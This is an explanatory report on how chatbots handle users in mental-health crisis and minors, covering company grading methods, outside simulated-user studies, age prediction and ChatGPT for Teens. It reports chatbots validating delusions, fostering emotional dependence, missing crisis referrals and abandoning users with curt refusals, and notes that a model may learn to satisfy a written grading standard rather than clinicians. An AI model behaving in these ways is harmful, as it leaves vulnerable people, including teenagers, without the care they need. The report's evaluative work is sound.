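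A chatbot can also withhold a dangerous fact but keep talking to the person who asked for it. The limited evidence favours this over ending the conversation abruptly. Morrin and colleagues compare a hard refusal to a therapist walking out of the room, and cite research in which patients whose psychotherapy ended early tended to do worse. They accept that this does not prove that chatbot refusals do harm. Patients who are already doing badly may also be more likely to drop out.

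Companion chatbots have an extra difficulty when they play a character. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has played a zany alien for months. If the young person becomes suicidal, a sudden switch to talking like a counsellor may be jarring, but the alien character is poorly suited to handling the crisis.

### How companies train and grade the answers

Companies start from written standards. OpenAI calls its guides taxonomies, and each describes a type of sensitive conversation and what makes a reply good or bad. For the man with the farewell messages, a taxonomy might list asking directly about suicide as good and drafting the messages uncritically as bad. Clinicians then write ideal replies to sample messages and rate the replies of different models. More than 170 clinicians supported OpenAI's work in these or similar ways in 2025. Engineers use the material to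 adjust a model that has already learned from ordinary text, to make it more likely to produce replies like the good ones.

Clinicians cannot rate every reply, so companies also use a second language model to judge whether each reply meets the standard. The score depends on what the company tells this grader to look for. In one set of tests that OpenAI published in October 2025, the main measure was whether a reply avoided content that the company's rules forbid, so a curt refusal would pass. A company can partly correct for this by also counting needless refusals, as OpenAI did for a later model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on how it tested that model.

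OpenAI now runs tests of this kind routinely. By the time it released GPT-5.1, it had added conversations about delusions, mania and emotional reliance to its standard safety review, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

### What the companies' scores mean

OpenAI published the best-known results in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new version with the older GPT-4o on more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI also used an automated grader to compare the new version with the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type.

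| Type of conversation | Experts: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The experts' figures are relative reductions. If GPT-4o had given undesired replies in half of the conversations about severe symptoms, the new model would still give them in about 30% after a 39% reduction.

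The automated scores imply much larger improvements. For severe symptoms, the share of replies that broke the standard fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The different baselines probably explain part of the gap between the experts' ratings and the automated scores. But OpenAI also used its taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance. A model may learn to satisfy a written standard faster than it learns to satisfy a clinician.

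The clinicians did not share a single standard either. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the replies were undesirable, two raters guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' rate was only about halfway between chance and full agreement.

These scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, so 91% does not mean that ChatGPT failed 9% of the users who showed signs of suicidal intent. If 5% of real conversations about suicide were as hard as those in the test, and the model failed in 9% of these and 0.1% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be about 0.5%. These proportions are invented, and nobody can convert a test score into an overall failure rate without the real ones.

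Testing on hard cases can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its current tests around conversations its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose two models each fail 5% of all conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test of only the conversations the older model failed, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 95%, although neither is better.

With that caution, recent results from OpenAI suggest that its models are improving. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's tests with challenging prompts. It also improved significantly on conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may intend self-harm. When OpenAI tested both models with their protections for under-18s switched on, Astra did better in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance.

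Newer models sometimes do worse than older ones. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its new Claude models responded somewhat worse than earlier ones to some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer tests.

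Anthropic tests replies about suicide and self-harm without the claude.ai system prompt, to see how the model behaves on its own. This matters because a fix in that prompt protects only people who use claude.ai. Another company that builds a product on the same model has to write its own instructions.

### What outside tests found

Most tests by academics and public bodies use simulated users. One language model plays a person in distress, the chatbot replies, and a third model grades the conversation.

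The biggest differences are between products. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations, 120 per product, each with 20 user messages and 20 replies. Most of the researchers work for a Singapore government agency. The simulated users were six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The grader counted harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care.

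| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The researchers picked one Character.AI character because it was hostile, but the "Therapist" did even worse by this measure. Grok's result shows that a general chatbot is not always safer than a companion. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 20 conversations against 12, could easily be due to chance. Both models behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

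Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a good answer. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still did badly. When users moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. The companion apps often responded with sympathy but referred users to crisis help far less often. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the failures came from training, instructions or product design.

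Mock and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing a danger and acting on it in models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk entirely, 58% when it mentioned the risk but did not plan every step the situation required, and 14% when it planned every step, although the cases in that last group may also have been easier. Models sometimes skipped a step on purpose, nearly always because the teenager had already refused it, but a suicidal teenager who wants to tell nobody still needs help.

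Their test covered 18 models and 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. The researchers ran the scenarios with and without an instruction to put safety first, which also gave the user's age range. The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. It seems easier to get a model to stop doing something than to make it better at noticing hints.

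Failure rates also varied widely between models. Without the instruction, they ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each scenario branched into about nine versions, and the researchers counted a model as failing a criterion if it failed in any of them, so these rates are higher than the rates for a single version. If the versions were independent, a 6% chance of failure in each would produce an overall rate of about 43%, but in practice they shared much of their text. In a comparison of individual versions, the failure rate without the instruction was 20% when the teenager accepted help and 24% when the teenager declined it.

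*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature Medicine* study, reports that how concerning the replies are also depends on the user's condition. One of the researchers is affiliated with Microsoft AI. They ran 810 conversations between nine models and 30 simulated users, each with one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or getting help with a risky plan. A grader scored how concerning the replies were, from 1 to 10. Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Healthy simulated users with the same aims received less concerning replies. The researchers argue that ordinary support can go wrong when it reinforces the illness, as when a chatbot encourages someone in a manic episode to pursue a grand plan.

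Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The study's ranking is out of date because companies have since replaced some of the models it covered, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a model to expand 18 real cases of serious harm linked to chatbots into 2,160 scenarios involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. They then tested GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale in simulated conversations totalling 157,054 turns. The grader judged that 37% of the replies it rated made harm more likely, 53% made it less likely and 10% made little difference. The 37% is an average over four very different models, and the researchers used only cases known to have ended in serious harm and had the users'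 symptoms worsen in stages. The figure therefore does not mean that chatbots make things worse in more than a third of their replies to distressed people.

### Why safeguards can weaken over a long conversation

A model's earlier replies serve as examples for its later ones. As a conversation grows, the developer's instructions and any early warning sign make up less of the text, and models tend to use very long texts less reliably. Long conversations also give users more time to push back. Most safety tests are short, so developers may miss problems that appear late in a conversation.

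Weilnhammer and colleagues tested directly whether a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. They found the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation, replaced it with a calmer one, and continued both versions. Changing that single reply had a modest effect: later replies in the calmer version were less concerning by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and the difference lasted at least five turns. Replacing the user's previous message with a calmer one also made the chatbot's next reply safer, so the user and the chatbot can each influence the escalation.

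Mock and colleagues tested how the chatbot handled pushback by copying a conversation just after the chatbot had set a limit. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager pressured the chatbot emotionally. Without the safety instruction, pressure raised failures on mental health diagnosis and on substance misuse by about 12 percentage points each. With the instruction, the increase was still 9.9 points for diagnosis but only 4.0 for substance misuse. When a teenager turned down outside help, failures involving emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instruction and by only 1.6 with it.

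Developers can reduce how much a model's responses worsen over a long conversation. Morrin and colleagues describe a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 did worse as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version remained more stable. OpenAI estimated that its newer models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

However, 40 turns is still short compared with the harmful spirals that cause most concern, which often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Adam Raine sent thousands of messages. A company could cap session length, as Microsoft temporarily did for its Bing chatbot in 2023, but a cap can cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, much as a hard refusal does.

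Shorter tests can also mislead about how risk develops. Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped each conversation after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user flagged a clinically relevant failure. A reviewer pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that some models might have recovered if the conversation had continued.

### How far to trust simulated users and automated graders

Clinicians find simulated users fairly convincing. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave the exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and rated only 1% of them as clearly artificial. Clinicians also rated Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers as very or mostly realistic in all 12 assessments, but no real teenagers checked the simulations.

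Even if a simulated user's messages are believable, its behaviour over several weeks may not be, because it cannot lose sleep, stop taking medicine or ring a friend after a good reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues also told their simulated users to try to provoke a failure, so the results show which weaknesses a model has, but not how often real users encounter them.

Researchers may also test a different system from the one people use. Weilnhammer and colleagues and Mock and colleagues tested models through developer interfaces, which lack some features of the consumer products, such as memory, standing instructions and crisis classifiers. The extra safeguards could make the consumer products safer, while memory could help a harmful pattern continue from one day to the next. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the public products.

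The automated graders agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, but that is a low standard. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the grader and a clinician, and 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. A correlation of 0.49 means one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Averaging hundreds of scores removes much of the random error, but not a mistake the grader makes every time.

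An overall agreement rate can also obscure how well a grader does on the hardest judgements. Mock and colleagues' grader matched the clinicians' majority verdict 91% of the time, but most of those verdicts were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all. On the 58 verdicts about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

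Other studies have checked their graders less thoroughly. In Liao and colleagues' study, six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check the labels that the grader, GPT-5.4, gave to conversations. The grader used by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues read each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could not detect when a chatbot repeatedly endorsed a delusion.

A grader might also favour models from its own company. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude models both to play the users and to grade the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score, 1.02. When they repeated its test with GPT-5 in both roles, its score rose to 1.9. That still beat every other model's original score, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its first place, though the exact score depended on which model ran the test.

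### Whether better scores mean less harm

None of these tests shows that people come to less harm when a chatbot scores better. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's estimate that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies in live use by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. The estimate covers only what ChatGPT wrote, judged by OpenAI's own standard. If the old replies were hurting people, reducing them this much probably helped. But Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that making a chatbot more empathetic might reduce open encouragement of harm while increasing emotional dependence.

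Morrin and colleagues propose studying users as well as transcripts. After a conversation, researchers could ask how certain someone is of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they want to keep chatting. With consent, researchers could link transcripts to later hospital admissions and episodes of self-harm. They could also run supervised experiments in which volunteers use chatbots that differ in sycophancy or in how they end a conversation.

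Such experiments could detect changes in mood or certainty with a few hundred people, but detecting changes in serious harm would require far more. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 at-risk users comes to serious harm during a study, and that a better model halves that rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the largest chatbot companies have that many at-risk users, and they usually cannot tell what happened to someone who stopped writing.

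## Identifying teenagers and giving them a different product

A company has to identify which users are minors before it can give them a safer product. OpenAI tests its models with protections for under-18s switched on, but in ChatGPT those protections apply only to accounts the company has identified as belonging to minors. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult gets the adult version, however good the teen version is.

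### Three ways to find out a user's age

| Method | How it works | Typical errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared age | The user enters a date of birth | Minors claim to be adults | Very low |
| Age prediction | Software estimates age from how someone uses the account | Some minors pass as adults, and some adults lose features | Moderate, because the software analyses everyone's habits |
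| Age verification | The user supplies a selfie or an identity document | Some people look older or younger than they are, and some adults have no document or refuse to show it | High |

When users declare a false age, it is usually too high, because children who want adult accounts have a reason to add a few years and few adults pretend to be 15. Age prediction can identify some of these children, but it also mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors, and the company has to run it on adults to find the minors.

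Age verification can be wrong. When a company accepts a selfie, software estimates the person's age from their face, so a 17-year-old who looks 20 may pass. A document is stronger evidence, especially if the company checks that it belongs to the person presenting it. Persona, the firm that verifies ages for OpenAI, asks for a selfie, a document or both, depending on the country. When it collects both, it compares the selfie with the photo on the document. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images.

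Users have to trust both companies on this, and some won't. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one who would rather cancel a subscription and delete the account than send a selfie. Better technology could reduce the need for this trust. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes reusable age tokens, which let a person prove their age once on their own device. The device then gives each website only a flag such as "over 18", so the chatbot company never needs to see a face or a document.

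### What a chatbot can tell from the conversation

A chatbot can often work out a child's age from the conversation itself. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested this on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. Its main experiment comprised 1,050 scripted tests, and in many of them the researchers posed as children aged 5, 7, 9 or 11. Some messages stated the child's age or school year, with spelling to match ("i am in kindrgartin"). Others only hinted at it, for example with a simple sum or a question about a cartoon. The researchers then asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age.

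When the child had stated an age, the chatbots' estimates were right 93% to 99% of the time. When the child gave only hints, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the five chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although all five companies barred unsupervised children under 13. Some replied in childish language while denying that the user was a child.

The researchers wrote the children's messages themselves, and the experiments averaged fewer than five exchanges each, so they could not have detected a system that acts only after weeks of activity. But the results show that recognising a child and protecting one are separate steps. The model that writes the reply can adjust its tone for a nine-year-old while the account keeps its adult settings.

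### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began using age prediction across ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. It may also use the general topics of conversation. If an account is quiet during school hours, busy from four o'clock and full of questions about algebra, its user is probably a teenager, but a maths teacher could show the same pattern.

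The prediction can change, so OpenAI may move an adult into the teen version after years of ordinary use. The account stays open, and OpenAI sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age. Once Persona confirms that someone is an adult, OpenAI stops predicting their age.

OpenAI says it applies the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age. But Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that an age prediction can take up to two weeks. OpenAI told her that users get some extra content protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in the teen version.

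### Minors treated as adults and adults treated as minors

OpenAI's system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. This is the best-known error rate, and it comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so a 12% error rate would affect about 12 million of them.

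For the opposite error, suppose that ChatGPT has a billion adult users and wrongly restricts 2% of them. Both of those figures are invented.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million minors | 88 million | 12 million |
| 1 billion adults | 20 million | 980 million |

The error rate for adults is one-sixth the rate for minors, but there are ten times as many adults, so 8 million more adults than minors would be misclassified. Nearly one in five people in the teen version would be an adult.

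The estimate of 12 million may be too high, because teenagers who give their real age get the teen version whatever the model predicts. If half of all the teenagers did so and the model missed 12% of the rest, 6 million would get the adult version. The model also missed 12% only "at times", so the rate may have been lower at others.

Other reports give the error as a share of all users. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts it at about 10%. At that rate, 110 million of these 1.1 billion users would be in the wrong version. At most about 12 million of them could be minors, so OpenAI would be restricting nearly 100 million adults. More likely, the 10% and the 12% are the same measurement, described loosely.

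### How likely is likely enough

The rule that sets the threshold for responding to a possible crisis also works for age. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, C_false the cost of restricting an adult and C_miss the cost of missing a minor. The company should apply the teen version when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a minor is nine times worse than restricting an adult, the threshold for restricting an account is a 10% probability that its user is a minor, or 1 ÷ (1 + 9). Among accounts at exactly 10%, the provider would restrict nine adults for every minor it protects.

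If a missed minor again counts for nine units of harm and a restricted adult for one, the 12 million missed minors in the table account for 108 million units and the 20 million restricted adults for 20 million. Whether the company should lower its threshold depends on how many more minors it would catch and how many more adults it would restrict. Catching 4 million more minors while restricting 30 million more adults would be worth doing, because it would prevent 36 million units of harm and cause 30 million. If the change restricted 50 million more adults instead, it would cause more harm than it prevented.

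If 100 million of 1.1 billion users are minors, an account the company knows nothing about has a 9% chance of belonging to one. That is just under the rule's 10% threshold, so a new user would get the adult version until some small sign of youth appeared. A company that gives such accounts the safer version by default is acting as if missing a minor were more than ten times as bad as restricting an adult.

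The harm from each kind of error varies. Missing a 13-year-old is worse than missing someone who turns 18 next week. Wrongly restricting an adult does little harm if they can fix the error with a quick selfie, which is a reason for a low threshold, but it does a good deal more if they will not send one. The harm also depends on what the adult version allows. For erotic conversation, someone might judge missing a minor to be 99 times worse than restricting an adult, which gives a threshold of 1%. In the table, 1.2% of the users treated as adults are minors, so even these users would on average be above the threshold, and the company would need to verify many of them.

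### The delay of "adult mode"

OpenAI faced this problem with its plan to allow erotic conversations. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have them, a feature that became known as "adult mode". OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that users would get the under-18 version of ChatGPT if the company could not be confident of their age, and that adults would have ways to prove theirs. The company planned to allow erotic text but not images, audio or video. It first planned to launch the feature in December, then in early 2026.

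In January 2026, OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, according to the Wall Street Journal. They expected minors to find ways around the checks and adults to become unhealthily dependent. OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode in early March. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes its explanation that other work was more important to more users and that getting adult mode right would take longer. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely and wanted to do long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment first. On 6 September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

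Errors in age prediction were one of several reasons for the delay. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) lists them among OpenAI's concerns, alongside investors' alarm at illegal sexual images generated by xAI's Grok. The Next Web adds that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and suggests that investors, who saw little profit in the feature, may have been decisive. A perfect age check would have kept minors out, but it would not have stopped the model from producing illegal scenarios or addressed the advisers' worry about dependent adults.

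### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. It is ordinary ChatGPT with added instructions, classifiers and settings, not a separate app or model. OpenAI applies these additions when a user gives an age in that range or when it predicts that the user is under 18.

The content limits cover graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Other rules concern how ChatGPT presents itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it is conscious or has feelings. For example, if a girl asks whether it missed her while she was on holiday, it should not say it did.

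Teenagers can still make the chatbot's style friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that this may conflict with the rules, because a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally no matter what the chatbot says about itself.

For schoolwork, ChatGPT's Study Mode gives hints and questions instead of answers. ChatGPT suggests Study Mode when a teenager seems to want a quick answer, and a parent or teenager can set Study Hours, when new conversations start in that mode. ChatGPT also has Quiet Hours, when it is unavailable, and reminders to take a break. Parents with linked accounts can manage some settings, and their safety notifications now also cover eating disorders.

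A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and the teenager can end the link at any time. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company wanted the product to be safe even without parental controls, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

### How Google, Meta and Anthropic treat minors

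Google's approach is the closest to OpenAI's. It estimates whether account holders are over or under 18, and its classifiers check requests against rules written for teenagers. *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes Google's bans on flirting, simulated romance and claims of sentience. It also promotes Guided Learning, which breaks problems into steps much as OpenAI's Study Mode does.

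In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. It let them keep using its general assistant, with protections for their age. The pause also applies to people who say they are adults but whom Meta's software suspects of being teenagers (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*).

Anthropic, which allows only adults to use Claude, disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Users can get their accounts back by passing an age check with the verification company Yoti. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti deletes the user's data right after the check and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

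A false alarm is worse for an adult at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A 30-year-old mistaken for a teenager can keep using ChatGPT with some limits, but loses access to Claude until the check is done. If losing the whole account were five times as bad as losing some features, and missing a minor were still as bad as before, the threshold would rise from 10% to 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or about 36%.

### The Common Sense Media test

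*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, is the most detailed outside test of the OpenAI product of the same name. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them between 13 July and 17 August, before the launch, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts and the same kinds of account in both periods, and most of the accounts were registered to 13- and 17-year-olds. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the problems were fixed.

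Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play before and after the launch, and it generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and repeatedly told her to see a doctor. The institute's clinicians thought much of the advice after the launch was sound and some of it was better than before.

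The worst results were in directing teenagers to outside help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts about mental health called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
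| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% in the fourth row. This is a poor result, but ChatGPT had already missed 23% before the launch. The difference is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. A reply that only told a girl to talk to her mother also counted as a miss, although that may have been the most useful advice for some prompts.

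The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, because it was very large for some conditions. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but it rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of the 30 called for one.

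The institute treats five kinds of severe harm as "red lines" and expects a product to offer a crisis resource for at least 95% of the prompts in each that warrant one. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, on psychosis and mania, and on disordered eating. It offered some resource for 88% of the suicide and self-harm prompts both before and after the launch, and for 83% of the eating disorder prompts, up from 78%. These were failures to recognize a crisis or refer the user to help. They do not mean that ChatGPT helped teenagers hurt themselves in one case out of eight.

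After the launch, ChatGPT stopped asking questions in most of its replies, which may matter more than the hotlines. Before, nearly all the replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually a check on the teenager's safety, such as whether they felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did, so ChatGPT rarely checked how urgent the danger was. The new replies were about half as long, which should help a frightened teenager, but they used harder words, and their average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth.

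ChatGPT sometimes interfered with its own safety replies. When the tester described going four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT presented two replies and had the tester pick the better one. In another conversation, the tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to delete the disclosures from its memory. ChatGPT did so, but still recommended talking to an adult.

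### Friendship, homework and bedtime

The rules against acting like a friend had little visible effect. The institute ran 168 prompts about growing up and relationships, and most of the replies were much the same after the launch. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was probably deep blue. It turned down a teenager who had a crush on it, but told another, whose friends were worried about how much the teenager talked to it, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

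The study features were easy to avoid. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91% of tests but completed the assignment in all 80 tests, up from about 80% before the launch. During Study Hours, a teenager could return to ordinary ChatGPT by deleting "@study" from the start of a message. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is a reasonable choice for a study aid, but it will disappoint parents who expect Study Hours to block ordinary ChatGPT.

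Quiet Hours locked the app, but a teenager could bypass the lock by changing the time zone on their device. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single conversations of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several conversations. A teenager who opens a new conversation for each subject could therefore spend all evening on ChatGPT without seeing a reminder.

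### The disputed tests of alerts and age prediction

To test parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All four spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, the first three hours after a crisis message and the second three days after. After the launch, the other produced two alerts from 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. A parent does not need an alert for every message, so the speed of the alerts matters more than their number. Both came within an hour of the testing on those subjects, much sooner than before, but neither included the time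 of the conversation.

The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying messages than on how serious any one message is. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported OpenAI's alternative explanation, that linked accounts need about three hours before alerts work and much of the testing may have finished before then. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its conclusions.

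The accounts that had been linked for longer produced no alerts, which counts against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute did not publish how many of these accounts there were. A fair test would be to link new accounts, wait a day, and then start the same conversations. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts because of a crisis that evening has no working alerts for the first few hours and may not know it.

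The test of age prediction used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about lockers, puberty, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the stated age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

OpenAI replied that its system deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks. Seven days is too short to show that the accounts would never have switched. Relying on one sentence could also misclassify adults, since a novelist may write "I'm 13" in a character's voice and a parent may lend a child their phone.

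The threshold rule suggests that OpenAI is still too slow. Suppose that 3% of the accounts registered to adults belong to minors, and that a minor is 20 times as likely as an adult to write that they are 13. If a user writes this, the probability that they are a minor rises from 3% to about 38%. With a threshold of 10%, OpenAI should apply the teen version immediately and let any affected adults verify their age. These numbers are invented, but waiting two weeks would be justified only if the statement were very weak evidence.

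OpenAI also disputes the finding on hotlines. It told Fried that, in its much larger data, ChatGPT showed hotline resources to under-18s more often during the study period. Both claims could be true, because the institute measured how often ChatGPT named a hotline in reply to a fixed set of prompts, while the total shown to teenagers also depends on how many of them use ChatGPT and what they talk about. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

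Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. It showed OpenAI a draft and made some corrections, but gave the company no say over the ratings. Funding from OpenAI would more likely soften a verdict, so it does not explain such a harsh one. But alarming results help Common Sense Media's campaigns on children's use of technology.

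### What a before-and-after test can show

Repeating the same prompts on similar accounts shows whether ChatGPT's behaviour changed, because harder questions can't explain any difference. It also shows how the product performed in September, which is what parents most need to know. If ChatGPT fails to ask a safety question, that is a fault whether or not the teen version introduced it.

The design cannot show that ChatGPT for Teens caused the changes. OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and September, and the institute accepts that it cannot separate the two effects. The testers also used new accounts for the second round, with memory switched on, so different histories could have affected the replies. They did not measure how consistently they scored the replies.

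Testing adult accounts in both periods would have helped show whether the teen version caused the change. The share of replies naming a hotline fell by 10 percentage points on the teen accounts. If it had also fallen by 8 points on adult accounts, a change to ChatGPT as a whole would probably explain most of the drop, and the teen version only about 2 points. If it had not fallen on adult accounts, the teen version would be the likely cause.

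OpenAI could run an even better comparison because it introduced the new features to teenagers' accounts gradually. For a time, only some accounts had the features, though all presumably used the same model. If OpenAI chose the order at random, comparing the two groups in the same week would show what the features changed. OpenAI could also use real conversations, which 390 prompts written by adults can't replace.

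## What protection costs users and how designers try to keep the benefits

A safeguard can take something useful away from users, whether or not it protects them. A teenager may lose a companion chatbot, an adult may get the teen version by mistake, and a suicidal man may get only a telephone number. Some of these losses are justified. To judge which, a company has to know what people were getting from the product and what they will do without it.

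### Who bears the costs

A refusal does the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask. Someone with a therapist and a supportive family can shrug off a curt reply, but Kaveladze and colleagues point out that withholding support may harm users who have no workable alternative. Saltz and Leibowicz add that when a chatbot cuts off a conversation in which it could have helped, abandoning the person may itself be a harm.

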